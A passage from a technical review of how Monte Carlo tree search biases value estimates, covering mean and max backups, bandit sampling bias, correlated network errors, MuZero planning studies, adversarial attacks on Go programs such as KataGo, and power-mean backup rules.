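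In *Asymmetric Move Selection Strategies in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Liu and Tsuruoka (2016) argue that the program should treat the two players' positions differently. In positions where the program moves, it needs careful estimates that are not too optimistic. In positions where the opponent moves, it only has to find one reply good enough to refute the program's move. They used a selection rule that spreads visits more evenly in the program's positions and kept the standard rule in the opponent's. In 9×9 Go, their program won 57.7% of its games against the standard version at its best setting, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. They measured only wins, so the result does not show that the estimates became less biased.

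The average can also be misleading when the good outcomes lie deep in the tree. Liu and Tsuruoka describe an example from earlier research in which a single player repeatedly chooses between stopping and going on. With ten steps, stopping at once gives a reward of 0.9, each later stop gives 0.1 less, and going on to the very end gives 1. The average for going on starts near 0.8 and falls as the search explores further, so the search spends almost all its time on stopping at once. According to *AlphaBeta is not as good as you think* (2025), Monte Carlo tree search can, in the worst case, take time doubly exponential in the size of the tree to converge, whereas minimax takes at most exponential time.

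### A search that never overestimated

A problem with only one player has no opponent whose averages could reverse the error. Mern and Kochenderfer (2021) tested such a case in *Empirical Error Bounds for Monte Carlo Search*. An agent moved around a 10×10 grid with rewards of 10 and 3 and penalties of 10 and 5. Each step went in the intended direction 70% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. The leaf scores came from a good precomputed policy, with random noise between −0.1 and +0.1 added to each.

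Mern and Kochenderfer counted how often Monte Carlo tree search overestimated the value of its chosen action by more than a fixed margin. It never did, whatever the number of simulations. They attribute this to the early simulations, whose results stay in the average after the search has found better actions. They call the resulting underestimation a well-known problem, which programmers often correct by taking maximums once the search has ended.

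This is weaker evidence against overestimation than it may appear. The stated margin is 0.1, apparently for the whole study, and noise could raise a leaf score by at most 0.1, so it could hardly have caused an overestimate large enough to count. The study is better evidence that the average is too low than that averaging protects a search from large evaluation errors.

### Moves that look bad by chance

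The errors described so far come from combining the moves' averages. Each move's average is also biased, because earlier results determine which positions the search explores next.

Statisticians study this in the bandit problem, in which someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs and sees a random payoff each time. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves that, under two conditions, the observed average of every option is on average no higher than its true average payoff. The first condition is that a higher observed average never makes an option less likely to be chosen next. The second is that when an option is not chosen, its results don't affect which other option is. Most common selection rules meet both.

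The proof relies on the fact that further tries correct the average of an option that starts with good luck, but an option that starts with bad luck gets few further tries. The same effect probably lowered double Q-learning's estimates in the previous section.

Nie and colleagues give a small example that can be calculated exactly. Suppose a position has two moves, and a playout after either move is equally likely to end in a win (1) or a loss (0). The program runs one playout for each move, then a third for the move with the better result, or for move A if they are tied. The table shows the expected value of each move's average after the third playout.

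| A's first playout | B's first playout | Third playout | Average of A | Average of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win | Win | A | 0.75 | 1 |
| Win | Loss | A | 0.75 | 0 |
| Loss | Win | B | 0 | 0.75 |
| Loss | Loss | A | 0.25 | 0 |
| Average of all four | | | 0.4375 | 0.4375 |

Both moves have a true average of 0.5, and both estimates are 0.0625 too low on average. In general, if the moves win with probabilities $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, the bias of A's estimate is $-\tfrac12\,\mu_A(1-\mu_A)\,\mu_B$. If B never wins, A always gets the third playout, and A's estimate is unbiased.

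In larger simulations with two or five options and payoffs with a standard deviation of 1, Nie and colleagues found averages that were 0.25 to 0.37 too low after 8 to 40 tries. The bias lasts longest if the selection rule always takes the option with the best average so far. If the rule adds a bonus for options with few tries, as the exploration term does in tree search, the average of the best option soon becomes nearly correct, but the averages of weaker options can stay too low.

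The exploration term also makes the search revisit underrated moves, though this can take a long time. Suppose the leading move has an average score of 0.20, a prior of 0.6 and nine tenths of the visits. Another move is just as good, but it has a prior of 0.05 and scored −0.20 on its only visit. Under AlphaGo Zero's selection rule with an exploration constant of 1, the search does not return to this move until the position has about 300 visits.

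### Why the chosen move can still be overrated

The example with three playouts also shows the optimizer's curse. If the program reports the higher of the two averages, the four rows give 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.25. Their mean is 0.6875, which is 0.19 too high, although each move's own average is 0.06 too low. If the program instead reports the average of the move with the most playouts, the mean is 0.625, which is 0.125 too high. Each move's average is low because a move that starts with bad luck gets fewer further playouts to dilute it, but the program mainly reports moves that have had good luck.

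A mean backup over all three playouts gives exactly 0.5 on average. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, prove a result that explains why. Let $N$ be the number of tries an option gets and $\bar X$ its observed average, so that its payoffs add up to $N\bar X$. However the program picks its options, the average total equals the true mean times the average number of tries:

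$$E[N\bar X] = \mu\,E[N].$$

The program decides on each try before it sees the payoff, so every try adds $\mu$ on average. The totals of all the moves are therefore correct on average, and so is their sum divided by a fixed number of playouts. The bias appears only when the program divides a move's total by its own, luck-dependent number of tries. Since $E[N\bar X]$ also equals $E[N]\,E[\bar X]$ plus the covariance of $N$ and $\bar X$, the bias of a single option is

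$$E[\bar X] - \mu = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\bar X, N)}{E[N]}.$$

The covariance is positive if options with higher averages get more tries, and the bias is then negative.

Shin and colleagues distinguish three ways results can influence the data. Trying promising options more often makes their averages too low. Stopping as soon as the results look good makes the averages too high, and so does choosing the best-looking option at the end. A method that does all three can produce averages that are too high or too low. One such method, lil'UCB, stops when one option has received far more tries than the others together and then reports that option. Shin and colleagues proved that its reported average is always too high, whatever the payoffs.

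A game program resembles lil'UCB if it stops searching early when one move has a clear lead in visits. In simulations of lil'UCB with three options, the bias was larger when the options differed more in value, because the method stopped sooner and collected less data. A program that plays an obvious move quickly may therefore report a less accurate score than one that searches for its full time, even though the move is probably right.

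These theorems assume that an option's payoffs always follow the same distribution. Coulom noted that this does not hold in a search tree, where the scores below a move change as the search finds better replies. The theorems therefore show which biases to expect from playouts but not how large they are in a growing tree.

### Why the protection fades as the search grows

Over a long search, the mean backup comes to resemble a max backup, because the best-looking move gets a growing share of the visits. Coulom describes the limit, where the mean of every position converges to the value of its best move and the tree becomes a minimax tree.

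AlphaGo Zero's selection rule gives an estimate of how fast this happens. Suppose a move's average lies $\Delta$ below the best one. The search keeps returning to the move until its exploration term has shrunk to about $\Delta$. With prior $P$, exploration constant $c$ and $N$ visits to the position, this happens after about $cP\sqrt{N}/\Delta$ visits to the move. Its share of all the visits is then about $cP/(\Delta\sqrt{N})$. Multiplying by $\Delta$ gives the amount by which the move lowers the mean:

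$$\frac{cP}{\Delta\sqrt{N}} \cdot \Delta = \frac{cP}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

The gap cancels out because the number of visits a bad move gets is inversely proportional to its gap. If the inferior moves have a combined prior of 0.4 and $c$ is 1, they lower the mean by about 0.013 after 1,000 visits and 0.001 after 100,000. This estimate holds only when the search is large enough for the best move's exploration term to be negligible.

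The overestimation bias returns as this shortfall disappears. In the earlier example of 30 equal chess moves, with errors of 5 percentage points and equal priors, suppose the search cannot look beyond the first move, so each move keeps its first score. After one visit to each move, the mean backup is correct on average, at 50%. After 10,000 visits, it is about 59.7%, almost the same as the 60.2% of a max backup, because almost all the visits have gone to the move with the largest positive error.

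A real search helps correct such errors by looking deeper. The search visits an overrated leaf more often, and each new visit usually adds the score of a different position below it. After 100 visits, the leaf's own score makes up 1% of its average. If the errors in the new scores are independent of the first, the average falls toward its proper level, and the search turns to other moves.

As the tree grows, each average includes more leaves, which reduces its noise, but the visits also concentrate on the moves that look best, which brings back the bias of the maximum. Coulom's max backup was less than half a point too high in large searches, so with playouts the noise seems to shrink fast enough to keep this bias small. Each playout has its own randomness, but a value network's errors in neighbouring positions may be much more alike, so averaging would reduce them less.

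### Measurements on MuZero

MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, is a test of averaging with neural networks. During search, it uses a neural network instead of the game's rules to predict an internal representation of the position after each move, and another network scores that representation. Prediction errors can build up as the search looks further ahead.

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero on 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row) and three Atari games to find out why it plays well although its predictions become less accurate with depth. At every point in a game, they compared the network's scores for positions predicted several moves ahead with its scores for the real positions, after averaging the scores over 1, 15 or 30 successive positions. In the two board games, these numbers match the average depth of search trees with 1, 400 and more than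 10,000 simulations.

In Go, the error without averaging grew as the predictions went further ahead. It was much lower with averages over 15 or 30 positions. Guei and colleagues think this is because the predicted scores were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so the errors partly cancelled. The pattern was similar in Gomoku, with the error levelling off at about 0.2. Averaging over 30 positions in Gomoku gave almost the same result as averaging over 15, since most games last only 30 to 40 moves.

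In the Atari game Pong, averaging made no significant difference. The predicted scores stayed too high or too low by a similar amount, so averaging them did not cancel the errors. Guei and colleagues used smaller searches for Pong, with 15 and 30 positions matching 50 and more than 400 simulations.

These tests compared predictions with the network's own score for the real position, so they measure the errors that prediction adds but not the network's misjudgments of positions it sees directly. The tests also averaged scores along the moves of one game, while a search averages over many branches that it selects partly because of their scores. Guei and colleagues argue mathematically that the search still converges to the best move, but their argument requires the average error to shrink toward zero, an assumption they base on the measurements and do not prove.

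They also varied the number of simulations per move and measured how well MuZero played. More simulations improved play in Go and Gomoku. In Pong, the number made no difference because MuZero already played almost perfectly. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell when the search reached thousands of simulations. Guei and colleagues suggest that accumulated errors in the predicted scores may have harmed the larger searches.

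## Errors that averaging does not remove

Averaging cancels only the part of the evaluation error that differs between positions. Playouts and value networks both make errors shared by the positions below a move, but repeated visits affect the two methods differently.

### Evaluating one position many times

Averaging more playouts from the same position removes the luck of a single playout, but not the error they share, which is the gap between random play and perfect play. A value network is deterministic, so evaluating the position again returns the same number. A Go program can rotate or mirror the board to get up to eight versions of a position, which the network may score slightly differently. But if the network scores that kind of position wrongly, it will probably do so in all of them.

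Visiting a position again helps only because the search reaches later positions that the network has not yet scored. This works well if a later position reveals what the network missed, such as a capture or the exact result of a finished game, but badly if the feature that misled the network is still on the board. Averaging did not help in the Pong tests by Guei and colleagues because of lasting errors of this kind.

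### The variance floor

Suppose a search has collected $n$ scores below a move. Their errors each have variance $v$, and every pair of errors has correlation $r$. The variance of their sum is the total of $n$ variances of $v$ and $n(n-1)$ covariances of $rv$. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the average:

$$\frac{nv + n(n-1)\,rv}{n^2} = v\left(r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right).$$

As $n$ grows, the second term shrinks toward zero and the first stays the same, so the variance never falls below $vr$. The table shows the typical error of the average, in percentage points, when a single score has a typical error of 5.

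| Number of scores | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 10 | 1.58 | 2.18 | 3.71 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 1.65 | 3.55 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 1.58 | 3.54 |

If the errors in the scores have a correlation $r$ of 0.1, averaging the first ten scores reduces the error to 2.18 points, and adding the next 9,990 reduces it only to 1.58. However many scores the search averages, the error never falls below that of $1/r$ independent scores, which is ten scores when $r$ is 0.1 and two when $r$ is 0.5.

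Using a single correlation for all pairs of errors is a simplification. Two positions one move apart are nearly identical inputs to a network, while positions twenty moves apart may have little in common. A deeper search can therefore slowly reduce the error below the floor for its first few plies, provided that the later positions differ in the feature that caused the error.

### Harmless among siblings, decisive one level up

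An error shared by several moves does not affect the choice among them. Suppose White can play move A, which leads to closed positions, or move B, which leads to open ones. The true value of a position is the share of games that a strong player would win from it. The network scores every closed position 10 points too high for White and every open position correctly. After move A, the scores of all Black's replies have the same error, so the search still ranks them correctly and finds the best one.

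If move A is worth 50% at the root and move B, which does not have the error, is worth 55%, A averages 60%, so White plays A and loses 5 points. More visits to A do not correct this, because they add more closed positions that are each rated 10 points too high. A max backup would also give 60%, so the choice of backup makes no difference here.

The optimizer's curse returns when there are many moves, each with its own shared error. In the earlier example of 30 equal chess moves and errors of 5 points, averaging 100 independent scores per move reduced the overestimate from 10.2 points to about 1. If errors below the same move instead have a correlation of 0.5, while errors below different moves stay independent, each move's average has a typical error of 3.55 points. The highest of the 30 averages is then about 7.3 points too high, so averaging 100 leaves per move removes less than a third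 of the bias.

In practice, errors below different moves will also be somewhat alike. If $q$ is the correlation between them, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of a single error and $m$ the average highest error from the earlier table (2.04 for 30 moves), the overestimate for moves of equal value is

$$\sigma\, m\, \sqrt{\,r - q + \frac{1-r}{n}\,}.$$

With $q$ at 0.3, the overestimate in the example falls from 7.3 points to 4.6. If $q$ equals $r$, it falls to 0.7 and keeps shrinking as the search grows. The lasting bias depends on how much more similar the errors are within a branch than between branches. A low policy prior can also keep a good move out of the search altogether, and then no later evaluation can correct the mistake.

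The gap between the moves determines how large a shared error a search can tolerate. In *Executable Agentic Memory for GUI Agent*, Qin, Yue and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on this error for a program that operates phone apps by running Monte Carlo tree search on a map of their screens. The program scores the leaves with a learned model instead of playouts. At worst, the model underrates the best action and overrates a rival by the same amount, so the best action still ranks first if the model's bias is less than half the gap between them. The number of simulations the search needs grows roughly as 1/(gap − 2 × bias)².

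For a gap of 10 points, a bias of 2.5 points quadruples the number of simulations needed, and a bias of 4.5 points multiplies it by 100. At 5 points, half the gap, the guarantee disappears. The proof covers tasks with no opponent, and its reference value is the chance of success when the program acts at random afterwards, so it does not carry over directly to chess or Go. The half-gap limit follows from arithmetic and holds in any search.

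### Two attacks on Go programs

Researchers have found large shared errors in strong Go programs by training opponents to look for them. When one player's behaviour is fixed, only the other player has choices to make, so a learning program can train to beat that particular opponent. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) did this in *Approximate Exploitability* against a version of AlphaZero they had trained. Even without search, their AlphaZero won every test game against Pachi, an established Go program, when Pachi ran 100,000 simulations.

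The trained opponent learned to beat AlphaZero no matter how many simulations AlphaZero used, though training took longer when it used more. The opponent kept playing until the board was almost full. AlphaZero then passed, a move its network had scored at 1.0, a certain win. The opponent also passed, which ended the game, and AlphaZero lost. Timbers and colleagues guess that such boards came up in self-play only at the very start of training, and that the network later stopped evaluating them as losses.

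The loss depends on the scoring rules. Human players would remove the opponent's dead stones and count the game as a win for AlphaZero, but most computer Go software does not remove them. Under the rules the program was playing by, the score of 1.0 had the largest possible error.

A search should correct this error easily, because the second pass ends the game and gives an exact result. But the network also gave passing a very low policy prior, so the move entered the search tree only near the end of the game, and the search usually had too few simulations left to find its value. In one case the search did lower the value of passing to 0.23 (0 is a loss and 1 is a win), but by then passing had so many visits that AlphaZero played it anyway.

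Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, used a similar method against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. Their first adversary also tricked KataGo into passing too early, and won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. After they added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a move could still change the result, the same adversary lost all 1,000 games.

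A second adversary, trained against the protected version with about 14% as much computing as KataGo's own training used, leads KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones and then captures the whole ring. The adversary otherwise plays so badly that it loses to amateurs.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
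| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

The last two rows are for KataGo without the passing rule, which made little difference at 4,096 visits. With 50 games each, the difference between 82% and 72% could be chance, but the overall decline is too large to be explained by chance. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move even on a powerful home computer.

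For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at more than 99%. The estimate often collapsed only one move before the adversary captured the ring. A shared error would produce this pattern. The ring stays on the board for many moves, so nearly every position in the search tree contains it, and the network probably misjudges nearly all of them in the same way. Only lines that reach the capture reveal the error, and a search has to be very large to find them early enough.

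Other programs' networks share KataGo's error. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but a player this weak should win no games. A Go expert among the researchers learned the strategy from the game records and, without computer help, beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. A second, independently trained network would therefore be a weaker check on the first than it seems, because both may overrate the same positions.

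### Defences against the attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network at only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks, and it won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing a ring.

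Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later KataGo networks and two other defences. One defence was nine rounds of training the program against the latest adversary and then the adversary against the improved program. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table gives the newly trained adversaries' results alongside the 2023 result.

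| Program | Visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Each row has a different adversary, trained with a different amount of computing, so the table can't be used to rank the defences. None of the defences stopped an adversary trained specifically against it. All the adversaries capture rings, though the shapes of the ring and the stones inside it vary. A human player would find every variant about equally easy to handle.

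Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that does not use a ring. The December 2023 KataGo gave away two stones for no reason and could not capture one back, because Go's rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. The adversary using this attack won 91% of its games at 512 visits but did worse than the ring attacks when KataGo searched more. Another adversary, trained against the program from the nine-round defence, won 81% at 512 visits and only 4% at 4,096. More search therefore defends well against some shared errors but poorly against others.

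The defences made attacks take more resources and protected well against adversaries the programs had already met. The newest network tested dates from May 2024, so these tests do not show how vulnerable later versions are.

The vision transformer result makes it unlikely that the convolutional design is the cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play training a likely remaining cause, since a program that plays only itself never faces strategies it would not choose. *Agents Explore the Environment Beyond Good Actions to Improve Their Model* (Unverzagt, 2023) gives a small example with MuZero playing Tic-Tac-Toe. After ordinary training, MuZero made about 340 bad decisions on average across all the decisions that can arise in the game. When it was made to play worse moves at the start of each training game, the average fell below one.

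Unverzagt examined one of the bad decisions and found that the network's scores were wrong in positions that arise only after a mistake. The search relied on those scores and picked a losing move. He offers this only as a plausible cause. A program that trains its network on averages from its own search can also pass such an error on to the next version.

### Attacks and selection bias

These attacks show that a shared error can survive averaging over millions of visits. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens, because the adversary was trained to reach positions where the network fails. The adversary's 72% win rate against KataGo does not mean that KataGo misjudges a similar share of ordinary positions.

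The ring games are also weak evidence about the optimizer's curse. KataGo's predicted chance of winning was above 99% even though many of its moves lost. At that level, only losing moves can be greatly overestimated. The scores therefore hardly separate winning moves from losing ones, and small differences and the policy prior decide between them. A program that perfectly corrected its scores for the bias from picking the highest would still blunder in these positions.

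Choosing the highest evaluation may matter earlier in the game, when KataGo enters such positions because it rates them above the alternatives. But the adversary also steers toward these positions, and win rates cannot separate the two influences. To measure the selection bias, researchers would need to compare the average signed error of the chosen moves with that of the other moves in ordinary games.

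### Slow revision

The 0.23 in the game against Timbers and colleagues' opponent suggests that the mean backup also reacts slowly when the search finds that a move is bad.

Suppose a move has 800 visits and an average of 0.90, on the scale from 0 to 1. The search then finds a strong reply, and every later evaluation below the move is 0.20. The best rival move has an average of 0.60. After $k$ more visits, the first move's average is

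$$\frac{800 \times 0.90 + k \times 0.20}{800 + k},$$

which equals 0.60 when $k$ is 600. If the search ends after 300 of those visits, the move still averages 0.71, and the program plays it although its last 300 evaluations were all 0.20.

The delay grows in proportion to the number of earlier visits. With 80,000 earlier visits instead of 800, the search needs 60,000 more to bring the average down to 0.60. A larger search is more likely to find the refutation, but if it finds it late, it has more old scores to outweigh.

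The calculation leaves out the exploration term, which usually sends the search to the rival somewhat sooner. But programs that play the most visited move change their choice later. If the first move has 1,400 visits and the rival has 200 when their averages meet, the rival needs another 1,200 to catch up, so the program would change its move only about 1,800 visits after finding the refutation. This explains how AlphaZero could pass with a value of 0.23.

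A max backup would lower the first move's value to 0.20 as soon as the refutation had that score. It would do so just as quickly if the 0.20 were a mistake, so when scores are noisy, updating this quickly also lowers some moves' values wrongly.

The slow revision of averages mostly keeps favoured moves overrated. An overrated move attracts many visits, so its average is hard to change by the time the search finds the problem. An underrated move has few visits, so a few good scores will raise its average quickly if the search returns to it.

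### Worse moves with perfect leaf scores

Monte Carlo tree search can also make worse decisions with more search even when no score is wrong. This is a form of lookahead pathology, which researchers first found in minimax search. Nguyen and Ramanujan demonstrated it in artificial games where every position is a win or a loss. In a won position, one randomly chosen move keeps the win, and each of the others loses it with a fixed probability, called the critical rate.

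At a critical rate of 1, every won position has exactly one winning move. Suppose each position has two moves and White has to choose between a winning move and a losing one. The table shows the share of positions below each move that are wins for White.

| Plies after White's move | Below the winning move | Below the losing move | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 50 points |
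| 2 | 50% | 25% | 25 points |
| 3 | 75% | 62.5% | 12.5 points |
| 4 | 37.5% | 31.3% | 6.3 points |
| 5 | 68.8% | 65.6% | 3.1 points |
| 6 | 34.4% | 32.8% | 1.6 points |

After the winning move, both of Black's replies lose, so every position one ply later is still a win for White. White then has one good and one bad move in each of them, which halves the share of winning positions. After the losing move, one of Black's two replies is a mistake that gives the win back to White. Both sides make more mistakes with every further ply, so the first move has less influence on the result. The difference between the two moves' shares of winning positions halves with each ply, or shrinks by a factor of $b$ when there are $b$ moves per position.

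A search that visits every position evenly down to ply six has 127 positions below each move. With perfect scores of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the winning move averages 48.0% and the losing move 42.5%, compared with 100% and 0% before any further search. In a much larger search that has covered only part of its deepest level, the effect of which positions it happens to have reached can outweigh the remaining difference, and the chance of choosing the winning move approaches 50%.

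Nguyen and Ramanujan's theorem says that this happens at a critical rate of 1 if the exploration constant is large enough to force the search to spread its visits evenly. For a search of $N$ positions, with scores between 0 and 1, a sufficient constant is

$$c \ge \sqrt{\frac{N^3}{2 \ln N}},$$

or about 8,500 for 1,000 positions. No practical program would use such a value, but in experiments the effect often appeared with far smaller ones, and Nguyen and Ramanujan expect that a better proof would lower the bound.

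The failure comes from averaging combined with too much exploration. A minimax search with the same perfect scores would pick the winning move at every depth, because a max backup excludes the values of moves that a good player would not make. With less exploration, the average would be closer to the minimax value. Consistent with this, when Nguyen and Ramanujan repeated their experiments with perfect scores, the loss appeared at high exploration constants.

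Another set of experiments used imperfect scores drawn from Stockfish's evaluations of won and lost chess positions. Each setting used 500 generated games, 50 plies deep, and searches of 10 to 100,000 simulations. At a critical rate of 1, more search made decisions less accurate for every exploration constant and number of moves per position tested. At 0.9, this happened mainly with many moves per position and a lot of exploration, and at 0.5 it almost disappeared.

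The cause is less clear in these experiments. Alpha-beta search with the same kind of scores also got worse in the artificial games when the critical rate was 0.7 or higher, so evaluation noise probably contributes. In Pearl's game, minimax gets worse with depth, but Monte Carlo tree search got little or no worse. Nguyen and Ramanujan could only test small versions of that game, however.

It is still unknown whether the effect occurs in real games. Many chess positions have a critical rate above 0.9, the range where the effect appeared in the artificial games. But many others have a rate near zero, whereas the artificial games keep the rate constant throughout. Nguyen and Ramanujan recommend that programmers plot playing strength against search size for their own application before relying on longer searches.

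### Too many simulations with a learned model

MuZero searches with a learned model, so it may predict a position wrongly as well as misjudge it. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) tried to separate these errors in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using eight tasks that included Atari games, simulated robot control, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and 9×9 Go.

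Running more simulations during training usually helped, but running too many harmed performance in many of the tasks. A second experiment, which left out Go, varied only the search that trained programs used during play. Programs that had trained with 10 to 50 simulations per move ran up to 625. At 625, the median reward was 4.7 percentage points below the baseline. Performance improved slightly in Sokoban and a robot-control task, and got worse in Minipacman, a simplified Pac-Man.

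Hamrick and colleagues suggest that accumulated prediction errors may cause this decline. To test this, they let the search use the real game instead of MuZero's predictions. Longer searches were then associated with higher rewards in every task except the Atari game Hero, although the typical gain was only about two percentage points. Prediction errors therefore explain part of the decline.

Prediction errors in the learned model do not explain all of the decline in reward as the number of simulations grows. In Minipacman mazes that differed from the training mazes, the reward began to fall at 125 simulations with the learned model and at 3,125 with the real game. Search with the real game has no prediction errors, so its decline must come from the value network or the policy prior.

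A further experiment points to the value network as a source of error. It replaced Monte Carlo tree search with a breadth-first search that uses the real game, tries all actions evenly and ignores the policy prior. Performance collapsed with any amount of search. In Sokoban, which has five actions, a five-step search scores the result of each action once and picks the highest score. The program did much worse this way than when it followed its policy prior without search.

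Hamrick and colleagues attribute this to the value network making larger errors on actions that the prior gives a low probability. The program seldom takes these actions, so it learns little about what follows them. Picking the highest of five scores then favours whichever unfamiliar action the network overrates most, as in the earlier example of one quiet chess move and five sharp ones.

Monte Carlo tree search declined much more slowly because the prior kept it close to familiar actions. This protection probably weakens as the search grows, since the exploration term eventually leads the search to try low-probability actions too. If the network overrates the positions that follow those actions, the search will keep returning to them.

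## Backup rules and corrections that reduce the bias

A program can reduce the bias by combining its scores differently, correcting the scores, or choosing its final move more carefully. Most published remedies address independent noise, and few address errors that many positions share, which averaging does not remove.

### Between the mean and the maximum

Coulom's mixed backup was a compromise between the mean, which is usually too low, and the maximum, which is usually too high. Dam, Klink and colleagues (2019), in *Generalized Mean Estimation in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, proposed another, with a single adjustable number, the exponent $p$. Their program, Power-UCT, gives a position the value

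$$V(s) = \left(\sum_a \frac{N(s,a)}{N(s)}\, Q(s,a)^p\right)^{1/p},$$

where $N(s)$ is the total number of visits to the position's moves. The program raises each average to the power $p$, weights it by the move's share of the visits, adds up the results and takes the $p$-th root. An exponent of 1 gives the mean. As $p$ grows, the highest average dominates the sum and the value approaches the maximum.

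Suppose three moves have these records, with scores from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win.

| Move | Visits | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0.70 |
| B | 30 | 0.50 |
| C | 10 | 0.20 |

The mean is 0.59 and the maximum is 0.70. With $p = 2$, the value is

$$\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.49 + 0.3 \times 0.25 + 0.1 \times 0.04} = \sqrt{0.373} = 0.611,$$

and with $p = 10$ it is 0.666.

For $p = 2$, the sum under the root equals the square of the mean plus the variance of the moves' averages, with both weighted by visits. The power mean therefore adds more to the mean when the averages differ more, whether the differences come from the moves' strength or from noise. In the example of 30 equal chess moves with errors of 5 percentage points, equal visits and no further search, an exponent of 2 overestimates the position by about 0.25 points, an exponent of 10 by about 2 points, and a max backup by 10.2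 points.

The result also depends on where the scale starts. If the program adds 1 to the three averages above, applies the formula with $p = 2$ and subtracts 1 again, it gets 0.598 instead of 0.611. On a scale from 0 to 1, the correction is largest in positions that look bad for the player to move. Two equally visited moves with averages of 0.15 and 0.05 get a value of 0.112 instead of the plain average of 0.10, while averages of 0.95 and 0.85 get 0.901 instead of 0.90. This is awkward in a game, because all moves in a lost position have the same true value and the differences between their scores come entirely from errors.

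Dam and colleagues tested the formula with playouts on tasks without an opponent. In FrozenLake, an agent crosses an 8×8 grid of ice with holes and moves in the intended direction only a third of the time. In the copying task, the agent reproduces a row of characters and searches once at the start instead of before every action. PocMan is a version of Pac-Man in which the agent sees only its surroundings. They scored FrozenLake by the share of successful runs and the other tasks by reward.

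| Task | Simulations | Mean | Power mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 4,096 | 0.08 | 0.12 ($p$ = 2.2) | 0.10 |
| FrozenLake | 262,144 | 0.69 | 0.81 ($p$ = 2.2) | 0.69 |
| Copying, 200 actions | 8,192 | 24.5 | 36.0 ($p$ = 3) | 27.9 |
| PocMan | 1,024 | 30.9 | 29.1 ($p$ = 10) | 14.8 |
| PocMan | 65,536 | 32.4 | 53.3 ($p$ = 10) | 15.0 |

In PocMan, running 64 times as many simulations improved results with the power mean but not with the mean or the maximum. The power mean's results are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers tuned its exponent on the same task, raising it until performance began to fall. MENTS, which uses another smooth approximation of the maximum, scored 54.1 in PocMan with only 1,024 simulations.

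The 2019 paper included a proof that the search converges to the correct value. In *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Dam, Maillard and Kaufmann (2024) pointed out that this proof has the same gap as the original analysis of UCT, the standard form of Monte Carlo tree search, on which Power-UCT builds. Both proofs assume that the averages converge faster than they do. Dam, Maillard and Kaufmann change the exploration term to $C\,N(s)^{1/4}/N(s,a)^{1/2}$ and prove that the average error at the root then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ simulations.

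The proven rate is the same for the ordinary mean, so it is no reason to prefer one exponent to another. The error in the theorem is also measured against the value obtained by backing up the evaluator's average leaf scores with exact maximums. If a value network misjudges those leaves, the search converges to a wrong value. Dam and colleagues allow for networks in their setting, but their experiments do not use one.

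In those experiments, the gains were largest in searches of moderate size. On a 4×4 FrozenLake grid with 8,192 simulations, the average reward was 0.31 for an exponent of 2 and 0.20 for the mean. With 262,144 simulations, the two were nearly equal, at 0.47 and 0.48. This is consistent with the power mean mainly correcting the mean's underestimate, which shrinks as the search concentrates its visits. In a taxi task, an exponent of 2 did better than the mean with 16,384 simulations (2.94 against 1.96) and worse with 2,048 (1.72 against 2.22), but these averages come from only 20 runs each. In artificial trees with noisy leaves, an exponent of 2 gave the most accurate root value among seven exponents from 1 to 16.

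*A Unified Perspective on Value Backup and Exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* puts the power mean in one framework with a second family of backups, which reward the search for spreading its visits. It tests the second family on Atari games with an AlphaGo-style search, so that family at least has some evidence from searches that use neural networks.

### Replacing part of each result with a maximum

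The power mean changes how a position combines the averages of its moves. Khandelwal, Liebman and colleagues (2016), in *On the Analysis of Complex Backup Strategies in Monte Carlo Tree Search*, instead change the result of each simulation on its way to the root. At every position on the path, the program mixes the result from below, $q$, with the highest average among the position's actions:

$$q \leftarrow (1-\lambda)\max_a Q(s,a) + \lambda\, q.$$

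The rule mixes the simulation's result with the position's best average, passes the mixture up, and includes it in the average of the action above. With $\lambda = 1$ this is an ordinary mean backup, and with $\lambda = 0$ every position passes up its best average, regardless of the simulation's result.

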